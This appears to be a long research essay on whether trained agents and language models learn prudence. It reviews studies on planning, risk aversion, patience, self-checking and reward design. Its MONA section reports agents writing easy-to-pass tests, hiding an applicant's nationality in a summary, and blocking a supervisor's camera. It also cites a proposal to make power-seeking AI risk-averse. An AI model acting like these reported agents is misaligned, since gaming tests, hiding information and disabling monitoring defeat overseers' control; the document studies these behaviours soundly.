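The third test changes the later outcome without further training the agent. Suppose a spare wheel reduces the loss from 20 to 0.5. That loss is worth 0.3 after fifty steps of discounting, so a repair that reduces reward by 1 is no longer worthwhile. A planner that registers the change should skip the repair immediately, while heuristics learned under the old loss should persist. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, note that animal researchers use a similar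 method to distinguish purposive actions, which stop when the outcome loses its value, from habits, which continue.

The fourth test presents a hazard that looks different, such as a battery connector working loose. A heuristic should carry over to the extent that the new hazard resembles the old ones, and planning should carry over if the agent's model covers batteries. The cue-driven robot, which responds to squeaking, should do nothing unless the battery squeaks. For a language model, the equivalent test would be a familiar problem in a new question format.

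In the fifth test, the tester removes the shaping term and continues training the robot. This mainly shows whether the task reward supports the precaution, and reveals little about how the robot chooses. If the shaping came from a potential and the robot has γ = 0.99, tightening was already the best policy, and further training should preserve it on all three accounts. If a flat penalty led a robot with γ = 0.9 to make repairs, it should eventually stop making them, perhaps sooner if it is a planner that updates its reward predictions directly. A robot that no longer explores may keep making them anyway. The tester should therefore also train new robots without the shaping term to see whether the task reward alone produces the precaution.

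| Test | Heuristics | Look-ahead planning | Incidental cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary cost, harm and delay | gradual response, perhaps not to all three | switches near the break-even point for all three | no response |
| Keep the cue, remove the harm | mostly stops repairing | stops, if its model is right | keeps repairing |
| Keep the harm, remove the cue | mostly keeps repairing | keeps repairing, if its model is right | stops repairing |
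| Change the later outcome without retraining | keeps repairing | adjusts at once if it registers the change | keeps repairing |
| Present a hazard that looks different | cautious if the hazard is similar enough | cautious if its model covers the hazard | not cautious unless the cue is present |
| Remove the shaping term and retrain | caution lasts if the task reward supports it | the same, but may adjust faster | the same, as long as the cue still works |

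### A worked example

Suppose the programmers of a training simulator link a squeak to the wrong variable, so that it sounds exactly when a repair is worth its cost. The robots can also observe wobble, repair cost and distance. After training, three robots all tighten the wheel 98% of the time when they hear the squeak and 2% of the time when they don't. One uses heuristics, one plans and one responds only to the squeak. The table below gives invented figures for how often each might tighten the wheel in the tests, at γ = 0.99. The repair costs 1 and the wheel is loose unless otherwise noted.

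| Situation | Better choice | Heuristics | Planning | Squeak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, with squeak | tighten | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Repair costs 9, with squeak | tighten | 81% | 96% | 98% |
| Repair costs 15, with squeak | drive on | 34% | 5% | 97% |
| Sound wheel, with squeak | drive on | 7% | 3% | 96% |
| Loose wheel, no squeak | tighten | 92% | 97% | 4% |
| Spare wheel fitted, with squeak | drive on | 95% | 6% | 98% |
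| Loose battery connector, no squeak | tighten | 71% | 38% | 3% |

A tester who didn't know which robot was which could quickly identify the squeak-driven one. A robot that tightened nine of ten silent loose wheels would almost certainly not be squeak-driven. But that result would be only about 1.7 times as likely from the heuristic robot as from the planner, so the tester would need to use the expensive repair or the spare wheel to tell those two apart.

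The battery result goes against the usual ranking of planning above heuristics. The heuristic robot stops because the connector shakes like a loose wheel, while the planner can't predict well what a loose connector will do. If the designers had given a bonus for repairs during training, removing it and retraining would not help tell the three robots apart, because all three would still tighten at γ = 0.99.

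### Why no single test is decisive

The heuristic robot and the squeak-driven robot both fail the spare-wheel test. But the heuristic robot's rule is sound wherever losing a wheel means a loss of about 20, and it responds correctly to silent wheels and false squeaks. Failing the test shows only that a robot doesn't recalculate when an outcome changes. A robot could also pass without planning if it followed a rule that responds to the displayed loss and training had varied that loss enough.

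A planner can also fail the squeak test. If loose wheels always squeaked in training, its model may have learned that squeaks precede lost wheels, so it predicts an accident and stops even when a squeaking wheel is secure. To distinguish this planner from an agent with a fixed reflex, the tester can keep the agent's parameters frozen and show it several squeaking wheels that stay on. A planner that can revise its predictions from recent observations should stop reacting to squeaks, while an agent with a fixed reflex should keep reacting.

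Planners may also have different goals. A planner that aims to arrive with all four wheels, no matter what else it loses, would accept a loss of 15 as readily as a loss of 1, so it would look like the squeak-driven robot in the cost test. The tests are therefore most useful together. Even then, an agent may plan in familiar situations and use heuristics or a shortcut elsewhere.

### Helping as the cost rises

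Mao and colleagues ran a version of the cost test at Google DeepMind. In their simulated orchard, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and cannot reach the trees. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit and dropping it for the short agent. A desert separates the yellow fruit from the red, so the tall agent gives up more eating time to help when the desert is wider.

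The agents trained on deserts of width 0 and every odd width from 1 to 15. The tests used even widths up to 20, so most of the widths were new to the agents. Their parameters no longer changed during the tests, but their memory let them adapt to each situation.

During training, the tall agent lost reward whenever its recent intake exceeded the short agent's. The loss at each step was β times the difference, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for three tall agents. Helping decreased as the desert widened. The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5, and the agent with 0.25 did not help at all once the desert widened.

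Mao and colleagues treat persistence at a rising cost as a sign of moral motivation, but only if the agent still responds to cost when its behaviour is morally neutral. Otherwise the agent might just be inflexible. They did not run that comparison, so they draw no conclusion about these agents' moral cognition. They also think it unlikely that the tall agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent. If they are right, the tall agents are probably responding to features of the situation other than the need for help.

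In a test of prudence, persisting beyond the break-even point would count against an agent because it suggests that the agent isn't responding to the stakes. But a higher β increases the training reward for helping, which raises the break-even point. We would therefore expect the same ranking of the three agents if each responded correctly to its own stakes.

The formula also makes it unclear how much reward an agent loses by crossing the desert. Each fruit's contribution to the lead shrinks by a factor of 0.975 per step, so its contributions over time sum to at most 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 times the fruit's value. If the tall agent stays ahead, the penalties for eating a fruit can therefore total up to 40β times its value, before discounting. Even at β = 0.25, the penalties exceed the value of the fruit once the lead has lasted five steps. A tall agent that is ahead may thus lose nothing by crossing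 a desert where it cannot eat, and the agent with the highest β benefits most from not eating. To find the break-even point, a tester must measure the loss using the reward that trained the agent.

### Goal misgeneralisation and the missing monsters

The experiment with the moved coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), which made the cue test well known in AI safety. In the game, the end of the level was the cue and the coin was the rewarded outcome.

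*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a case closer to prudence. An agent collected apples for reward while five monsters chased it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes were short and the monsters were present for most of them, so shields were about as important as apples. In a longer test the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

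The agent kept taking a precaution after the harm was gone, as a cue-driven robot would. Unlike an incidental cue, though, the shields had protected it. The agent had apparently learned that shields are valuable without learning that their value depends on monsters, and its training rarely included situations where that difference mattered. The test shows where the heuristic stops working, but it does not show that the agent learned the precaution for an irrelevant reason.

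In another of their simulations, an agent chopped trees for reward in a single run that never reset. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best strategy was to keep seven or eight alive. At first the agent chopped trees however few remained. Later it chopped only when more than six were left. It had learned to hold back when the stakes were higher, without a separate reward for sparing trees. The lack of resets probably helped, because the agent had to deal with the shortage it had caused.

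Later work such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has tried to control which goal an agent learns, and it also needed levels where the goals conflicted to tell which one the agent had learned. Testing for prudence likewise requires cases where a prudent agent and one following a shortcut would act differently. We would have to test the shield collector in episodes that continue after the monsters have gone, and the squeak-driven robot with loose wheels that don't squeak.

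### An agent that pays for time to compute

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning. The agent's network, based on a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, passes information from one step to the next, so the agent can keep working on a problem while it moves.

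The agent loses 0.1 per step and gains 10 for finishing a level. It also gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and loses 1 for each box it takes off. Nothing in the reward encourages waiting, yet the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, most often starting in the first five steps of a level.

This pacing can gain more reward than it loses. Ignoring discounting, an extra step makes up for its penalty if it raises the chance of earning the finishing bonus by one percentage point. If a failed level runs to the 120-step limit and a solved one takes 30 steps, the extra steps lose another 9 in reward, which lowers the threshold to about half a percentage point. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, its success rate rose by 4.7%. If that means percentage points, the improvement adds about 0.9 in reward, while six ordinary steps lose 0.6.

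The extra time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with six waiting steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. It earned 1 point immediately but could no longer finish the level. The box reward may contribute to this error. It equals the change in a potential that counts boxes on targets, but the agent keeps the points when time runs out, so it can still earn up to 3 points in a level it can no longer finish.

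Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the pacing was deliberate, partly by using probes, simple models that predict the agent's future moves from its internal activity. When a cycle began, the probe's predictions of box movements scored 51% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 68% at similar times without a cycle, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 otherwise. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent took the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

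They also trained new agents that could wait in place for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. As the penalty for waiting fell, agents replaced more of their pacing with waiting, which supports the view that they paced to gain time. However, the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant, although halving the penalty for waiting might have led an agent to wait longer. The benefit of extra time may fall off quickly after a few steps, or the agents may have learned when to pause without weighing the penalty closely. The proportion of levels solved also fell from 70% to 60%, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

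This is good evidence that training by reward can produce a small sacrifice that protects a later result. It also combines two of the accounts, since the agent uses the extra time to improve a plan, but a learned heuristic may determine when it pauses. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network develops better heuristics for when to think later in training.

### Changing the plan from inside

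Researchers can change an agent's internal activity as well as test how it behaves when its surroundings change. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on a Sokoban agent to read, for each square, which direction the agent would enter from and which way it would push a box.

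They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probes' patterns to the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point the agent towards the longer one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates for the network's three layers, with random patterns for comparison.

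| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the difference for the box's route in the third layer is hard to explain as general disruption. If the agent had been choosing each move by reflex, the researchers probably could not have redirected an entire route this way. The interventions show that the agent acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists mostly of examples in which it drops an unworkable route or assigns a box to a different target.

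Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar interventions on harder, standard levels. Changing the plan for a box produced the intended move 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any one of the three alternative directions as enough, because the agent often resisted pushes that would obviously trap a box. In most cases, if they stopped intervening, the agent formed a better plan and followed it. The agent therefore remained cautious despite some interference with its plan.

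They also looked for signs that the agent compares the values of several complete plans. They found none and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced part of the mechanism. Certain groups of units store the direction in which a box will leave each square. Learned connections, which favour straight lines over turns, extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

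To test whether these units matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the units carried from one step to the next. Erasing 59 units that store routes lowered the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing 37 other units lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the route units, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers found similar route units and connections in four other networks they trained independently.

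The boundary between heuristics and planning is therefore less clear in this network than in the three accounts. Each connection implements a local rule that takes little compute, but together the rules predict consequences many moves ahead and reject routes that fail. A behavioural test would probably classify the agent as a planner on ordinary levels, but the version that Taufeeque and colleagues adapted in 2024 would look much less capable on larger zigzag levels. It failed every zigzag level of 16 × 16 squares or more, however much computing time they gave it.

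## Language models: risk, delay and checking one's work

The Sokoban agent started with a random network and had to lose levels to discover that pausing helps. Before its reward training, a language model has already learned to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including insurance advice, safety manuals, proverbs about saving and worked sums that end with a check. If it recommends tightening a loose wheel, it may just be repeating what people write about loose wheels.

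Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks with rewards. The model could learn to be careful at any of these stages. Rewards for outcomes are the closest equivalent to the crashes and falls that the simulated agents learned from, but even these rewards may only strengthen a habit the model had already learned from text.

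### A precise target for risk aversion

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make language models risk-averse by describing a cautious character to them. They were following a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. The idea is that an AI with unintended goals, if it disliked risk enough, might accept a modest payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a small chance of seizing far more.

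The target is a formula for how much the agent values a change of x dollars in its own resources:

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01.

A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average utility of 0.5 × (−0.368) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684, the same as about $38 for certain. The agent should therefore prefer a sure $39 to the flip, but the flip to a sure $37. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, so avoiding every gamble would be a mistake.

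Utility never rises above zero under this formula. If the alternative is nothing, a 90% chance of $1,000 has a utility of about −0.10, while a 50% chance of any sum, however large, has a utility below −0.50. Such an agent would therefore prefer the likely $1,000, which is why paying it to cooperate would be cheap.

This kind of risk aversion goes beyond the prudence in the loose-wheel example, because this agent accepts $11 less on average by taking the $39, and its designers want it to.

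Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the description, each with 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the description in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without it. Training made each token of the student's answer more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Nobody played out the gambles or rewarded good outcomes, so the students could not have learned caution from losses.

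Zhang's earlier experiments on risk aversion used other methods, but the model could not lose money in those either. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2% of questions with astronomically high stakes. This rose to about 70% after it learned to imitate risk-averse answers at low stakes, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers instead added a pattern to its internal activity.

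However, a model can score highly on such questions without using the formula. In one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions, the first option has a 14% probability of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22% probability of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $890,000. At α = 0.01, the utility of losing $70,000 is so negative that it outweighs any difference in the gains, so the right answer is the option with the lower probability of loss. A model could answer correctly by following that rule, even if it could not judge how much risk is too much.

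### The same preference in other question formats

Dhoot and colleagues therefore changed the format of the questions. They placed the decision inside a larger task, had the model choose by calling a software tool, gave probabilities only in words, or asked the model to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option. In a fifth set of questions, the gamble was the right choice, so a model that always chose the safe option would fail.

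They tested two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on the benchmark's own low-stakes questions in three ways: imitating worked answers, imitating a mixture in which some questions had several equally good answers (tie training), and learning from preference pairs. The table gives the share of answers that fit the target formula. The first five columns of results are averages over the four changed formats that test caution, and the last covers the favourable gambles.

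| Model | Before training | Best character-trained student | Worked answers | Tie training | Preference pairs | Best student, favourable gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 90% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% | 95% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47% | 77% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 75% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 0% |

On both Qwen models, the character-trained students clearly did best. On the smaller Gemma model, two of the three benchmark-trained versions beat the student, and on the larger one, only the version given tie training did. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve students for each model but trained each benchmark-trained version only once. They picked the students using the original question format, before testing the new formats.

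The Gemma-4-31B student learned its teacher's preference for safety but not the calculation that limits it. This shortcut still produced the right answer every time in three of the changed formats, where the right answer was the safer option. When the student had to divide a budget, it put nothing into the gamble, although the formula called for between 8% and 69%. It also refused every favourable gamble, while the teacher, the same model with the description in its prompt, accepted all of them.

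This student was not over-cautious everywhere, as it chose the target option 61.5% of the time on the original benchmark's test for excessive caution, down from 82% before training. That test is hard to interpret because, in its first question, the option marked as too cautious is also the one a risk-neutral agent would choose.

The Qwen students learned rather little in the original format but did much better in the changed ones. Averaged over the three levels of stakes, the best students chose the target option 54% and 39% of the time in the original format, up from 44% and 19% before training. The instructions may explain the difference, because the original questions included an instruction to think briefly and return only the chosen label, and the changed ones did not. When dividing a budget, the Qwen students typically wrote about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens, while the Gemma-4-31B student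 typically wrote two. The description included an instruction for the teacher to write out the utilities before choosing, so the Qwen students probably succeeded by calculating, which is closer to look-ahead planning than to a heuristic.

The wording of the description also had a large effect. On all four models, statements about what the character is like worked better than instructions for what to do in a given situation. On Gemma-4-31B, with no worked examples or table of utilities in the description, statements about the character led to the target choice 83% of the time and instructions 56%. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" specifies what sort of character the model should be. If so, the training relies on what the model has already learned about cautious people. However, the character did not extend to choices where human lives were at stake instead of money. In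 those, the Gemma-4-31B students chose the target option 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 15% before training.

### Risk-averse but less patient

Character training had an unintended effect on all four models. Dhoot and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that test whether a model prefers immediate reward. The table gives the share of answers that favoured immediate reward, with the risk-averse figure averaged over all twelve students. They also trained students on three control descriptions, two of which are in the table: a risk-seeking character, and the keeper of a small-town mineral collection who never mentions risk. The third, a risk-neutral character, gave nearly the same results as the risk-seeking one.

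| Model | Before training | Risk-averse students | Risk-seeking student | Mineral keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 4% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 3% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, about half of the increase also appeared with the mineral keeper, so some of it probably comes from this kind of training in general. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase seems to depend on the risk-averse description.

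A possible explanation is that later rewards are usually less certain, and people who dislike uncertainty are often described as taking what they can get now. Whatever the cause, being averse to risk does not guarantee prudence, which also requires giving weight to later losses. If training makes a model more averse to losses but also makes it give less weight to the future, the two effects work against each other.

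### One now or two later

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested patience directly with a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet immediately or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language model could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or keep waiting. If it waited to the end, it received 2. The prompt explained the rules, and there was no risk of losing the later reward. Waiting is better for any agent with a discount factor above about 0.966 per step, because 0.966^20 is about 0.5.

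The researchers ran eight models, several of them released in 2024, through 84,540 such episodes. The models took the early reward in about one episode in six, and in more than a third of those episodes they took it at the first opportunity.

The role assigned in the prompt made a large difference. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child, and 5.6 times as high for one playing an older person, as for one playing an adult. A model that the prompt described as craving sweets had about four times the odds of one without that description.

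The models' stated reasons also suited their roles. Among models that gave in, 54% of those playing a child cited impulse or craving, while 64% of those playing an older person weighed costs and benefits. Of those that gave in near the end, about a fifth cited fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely learned this language from people's writing about self-control and did not become tired, though they add that a long wait makes talk of fatigue a natural choice.

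A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 episodes. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving from the prompt, it waited almost every time, so the roles seem to have caused most of the early claims. The two studies may share episodes, so they are not clearly independent evidence. The companion study has about 4,630 early claims, and the larger study classifies the reasons for 4,545 early claims by the same model.

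These results describe a disposition of models whose training had ended before the test, but they do not show how the models acquired it. The researchers did not compare versions of a model from before and after reward training, and the rewards of 1 and 2 did not change the models. The coin game in the survival study had the same limitation.

A model may also have read many times that waiting for the second marshmallow is wise. To find out whether it responds to the story or the payoffs, a tester could rename the sweets and make the later reward smaller than the early one. A model that still waited would be responding to the story. Even this test would cover only part of prudence, because the model postpones a gain and never takes a loss as a precaution.

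Comparing models with different training helps show where their caution comes from. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the effect extended to its economic forecasts. Such tuning usually aims to produce acceptable answers, not to win gambles, so the caution is probably a side effect.

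Training on mathematics may also change how a model handles risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models chose more rationally than conversational ones. They also made similar choices whether they read the odds or saw a history of past outcomes, while conversational models chose quite differently in the two cases. Comparisons between related open models suggest that mathematical training is a key factor. A model can thus become better at choosing between gambles without having been penalized for choosing a bad one.

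### Where self-checking comes from

Checking an answer is a more plausible example of a habit learned from consequences, because a model that catches its own mistake earns a reward it would otherwise have missed. The best-known claim that this happens is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a model trained only to predict text and used reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program could verify. The resulting model, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and for presenting its reasoning in the required format.

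During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and its score on mathematics competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to stop and re-examine its earlier steps. DeepSeek reported that this behaviour emerged without a rule for it or examples of it at this stage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the model from which R1-Zero was trained already produced self-reflection, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", before any reinforcement learning. So did several other base models (models trained only to predict text). Reward training may have made the habit more frequent or more useful, but it did not create it. Liu and colleagues also found that answers containing self-reflection were not reliably more accurate, so such phrases alone are poor evidence of effective checking.

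Liu and colleagues traced part of the increase in the length of a model's answers during training to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average, but it divides each answer's credit or blame by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each receive −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives −0.01, and each token of the long one receives −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly, so wrong answers can grow longer even if the extra text does nothing to correct them. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. Part of the growth in length was therefore not a sign that the model was taking more care.

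If reward training strengthens checks that already exist, it should work better on a model that makes them more often. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, Qwen checked its results and went back to try another approach much more often than Llama. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama levelled off at about 30%.

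The researchers then primed Llama by training it on worked solutions that contained these habits. After that, the same reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it had improved Qwen. Priming worked even when the solutions reached wrong answers, so the benefit came from the pattern of checking and not from correct examples. Priming with longer text that contained no reasoning did not help. Further training on mathematical text selected for the same habits also let Llama catch up.

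This is the clearest evidence here on what models learn from text and what they learn from reward. When Gandhi and colleagues primed a model with several habits at once, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking while others became less common. The model therefore learned from consequences which habits to keep, but it had already acquired those habits from text. The experiment used two small models and one kind of puzzle, in which results are easy to check, so the roles of text and reward may differ in other tasks.

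### When a check becomes a cost

R1-Zero gave up no reward by checking its work, because a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earned the same reward as one of 500, as long as it finished within the length limit. The Sokoban agent, however, lost 0.1 for every step it spent pacing. Writing extra text is a small sacrifice only if the designers penalise length or if the text uses up space the model might need to finish its answer.

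Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a check corrects half of the wrong answers but makes 1% of the right ones wrong. If q is the chance that the first answer is right, checking changes the expected reward by 0.5(1 − q) − 0.01q, minus any penalty for the extra text. A model with a well-adjusted habit would check only when the net change is positive.

| Chance that the first answer is right | Gain before any penalty | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.15 |
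|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.194 | check | check | check |
| 80% | +0.092 | check | check | skip |
| 90% | +0.041 | check | skip | skip |
| 99% | −0.005 | skip | skip | skip |

If checking carries no penalty, a model loses almost no reward by checking every answer, including those it should leave alone, so training does little to teach it when a check is worthwhile. Once checking is penalized, the model earns more reward if it checks only the answers that are likely to be wrong.

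Real length penalties do not set such a clear price. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compared each answer with other answers to the same question and calculated

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives its ordinary reward plus λ times a weight that the designers choose. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short.

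Suppose the weight is 1 and the answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A check of 400 tokens then reduces the reward for a correct answer by 400/4,000 = 0.1. If the answers range only from 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the same check reduces it by 400/800 = 0.5. The reduction depends on how much the lengths vary and is unrelated to how much harm a mistake would do.

A length penalty is also not potential-based, so it can change which behaviour is best. It can remove needless repetition, but a large enough penalty makes the model skip checks that would have caught serious mistakes. The Kimi Team found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so they introduced it only later in training. This order probably gives a model time to learn which checks help before the penalty applies.

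Most studies of self-checking count how often a model checks its work, which is a poor measure of prudence. The test from the previous section would be more informative. A tester would separately raise the penalty for writing more text and the reward for a correct answer, and see whether the model drops its checks on easy questions first and keeps them where an error would lose a lot of reward.

### Foresight from an overseer

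Rewarding a model for its final answer encourages it to prepare early for what it will need later, though its designers may not want every kind of preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that prevents the model from learning such preparation through later rewards and relies on an overseer for foresight.

Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus an approval score, in which the overseer judges how good the action looks as a step towards the goal. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, so the agent maximises

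immediate reward + approval

at every step, as if γ were 0.

A robot trained this way can still tighten a loose wheel, but whether it does depends on how well its overseer predicts the harm. Suppose the overseer knows about wheels and gives driving on an approval of −12 and tightening an approval of 0. Driving on is then worth −12 and tightening −1, so the robot tightens, even if no wheel ever came off in training. If the overseer sees little danger and gives driving on −0.5, the robot drives on, even if its wheels keep coming off.

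Approval resembles a shaping reward, but it is not derived from a potential function, so later rewards do not cancel a mistaken approval score. The mistake permanently changes which behavior is optimal for the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while its programs got worse. Under MONA, the model's reward for writing the tests depended only on an overseer's judgement of their quality, so it gained nothing by making the program easier to write.

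In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then used its summary to decide on the loan. The rewards for the decisions were biased by the applicant's nationality, which the summary was supposed to leave out. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the summary so that it could use it later, while the MONA agent did not.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could earn more reward by pushing in others. An agent trained over a long enough horizon first blocked the camera with a box and then pushed more boxes into the hole. Like prudence, blocking the camera accepts a small cost now to avoid a larger loss later, but here the loss avoided is a supervisor's intervention. MONA removed the incentive because blocking the camera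 earned neither approval nor credit for the later boxes.

These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent harmful preparation in simple tasks with few stages. They also show a tradeoff, because an agent trained with MONA cannot discover a useful precaution that its overseer fails to recognise. The agent can still exploit a mistake in the reward for a single step. If the overseer bases approval on how each episode turned out, later outcomes can again influence earlier actions. A developer may also still keep whichever agent has the best long-term results, which creates an outer loop that selects for those results.

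The character training that Dhoot and colleagues used is similarly structured, since it credits each token only with the teacher's rating of that token. With both methods, the agent can show foresight without having had to learn it from its own losses.

### Rewards based on later turns

When a user's request is unclear, a language model can guess or ask a question. A question takes the user's time and does not complete the task, so a reward based only on the next reply tends to favour guessing. If the reward also depends on what happens later in the conversation, the model might learn to accept the small delay of asking.

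In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead scored each reply by how the conversation went afterwards. For each candidate reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation several times. The researchers scored each simulated conversation on how well the model completed the task and engaged with the user, subtracted a penalty for length, and used the average score to train the model.

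Suppose a guess satisfies the user 40% of the time, and asking a clarifying question first raises this to 90% but incurs a length penalty of 0.05. If success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.85 for asking and 0.40 for guessing. If the user has already provided every detail and a direct answer succeeds 90% of the time, asking gains nothing and loses 0.05. A model that learned from these rewards and penalties should ask in the first case and answer directly in the second.

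The trained models completed document-writing, programming and mathematics tasks 18.5% better on average than the comparison models, and language models acting as judges rated their interaction 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time users spent fell by 10.4%. The study with people matters most because the models were trained with simulated users, who may be more patient or predictable than real ones.

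This is a closer example of a model learning caution from later consequences than the risk and waiting experiments are. The reward needed no special bonus for questions, since a useful question could earn its reward through the rest of the conversation. However, the model had already read many conversations in which people ask for details, so training probably selected and adjusted a familiar habit here too. The overall scores also don't show whether the model asks because the answer matters or because a request looks short. A tester could find out by giving it short requests that need no clarification and long ones that omit something essential.

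Simulating the rest of a task is harder when an agent operates websites. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded an agent for reaching intermediate milestones. The task itself gave a reward only for success at the end. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, got stuck partway through nearly half of its attempts. With milestone rewards, the smaller Gemma3-12B's success rate on a standard set of web tasks rose from 6.4% to 43.0%.

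Wang and colleagues state that milestones do not bias the agent against the real goal, but they also explain that their method uses a practical form of shaping that relaxes the guarantee of policy invariance. Their first statement is therefore more an aim than a mathematical certainty. Milestones may also fail to encourage precautions. Opening an order form is visible progress, but checking the delivery address before submitting the form changes nothing on the page. Unless the designers make this check a milestone, the agent must still learn its value from orders that go wrong.

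Incident reports on deployed agents cannot show how an agent learned a careful or careless habit. They record what the agent did after all its training stages, so they cannot show what it would have done if one stage had been left out.
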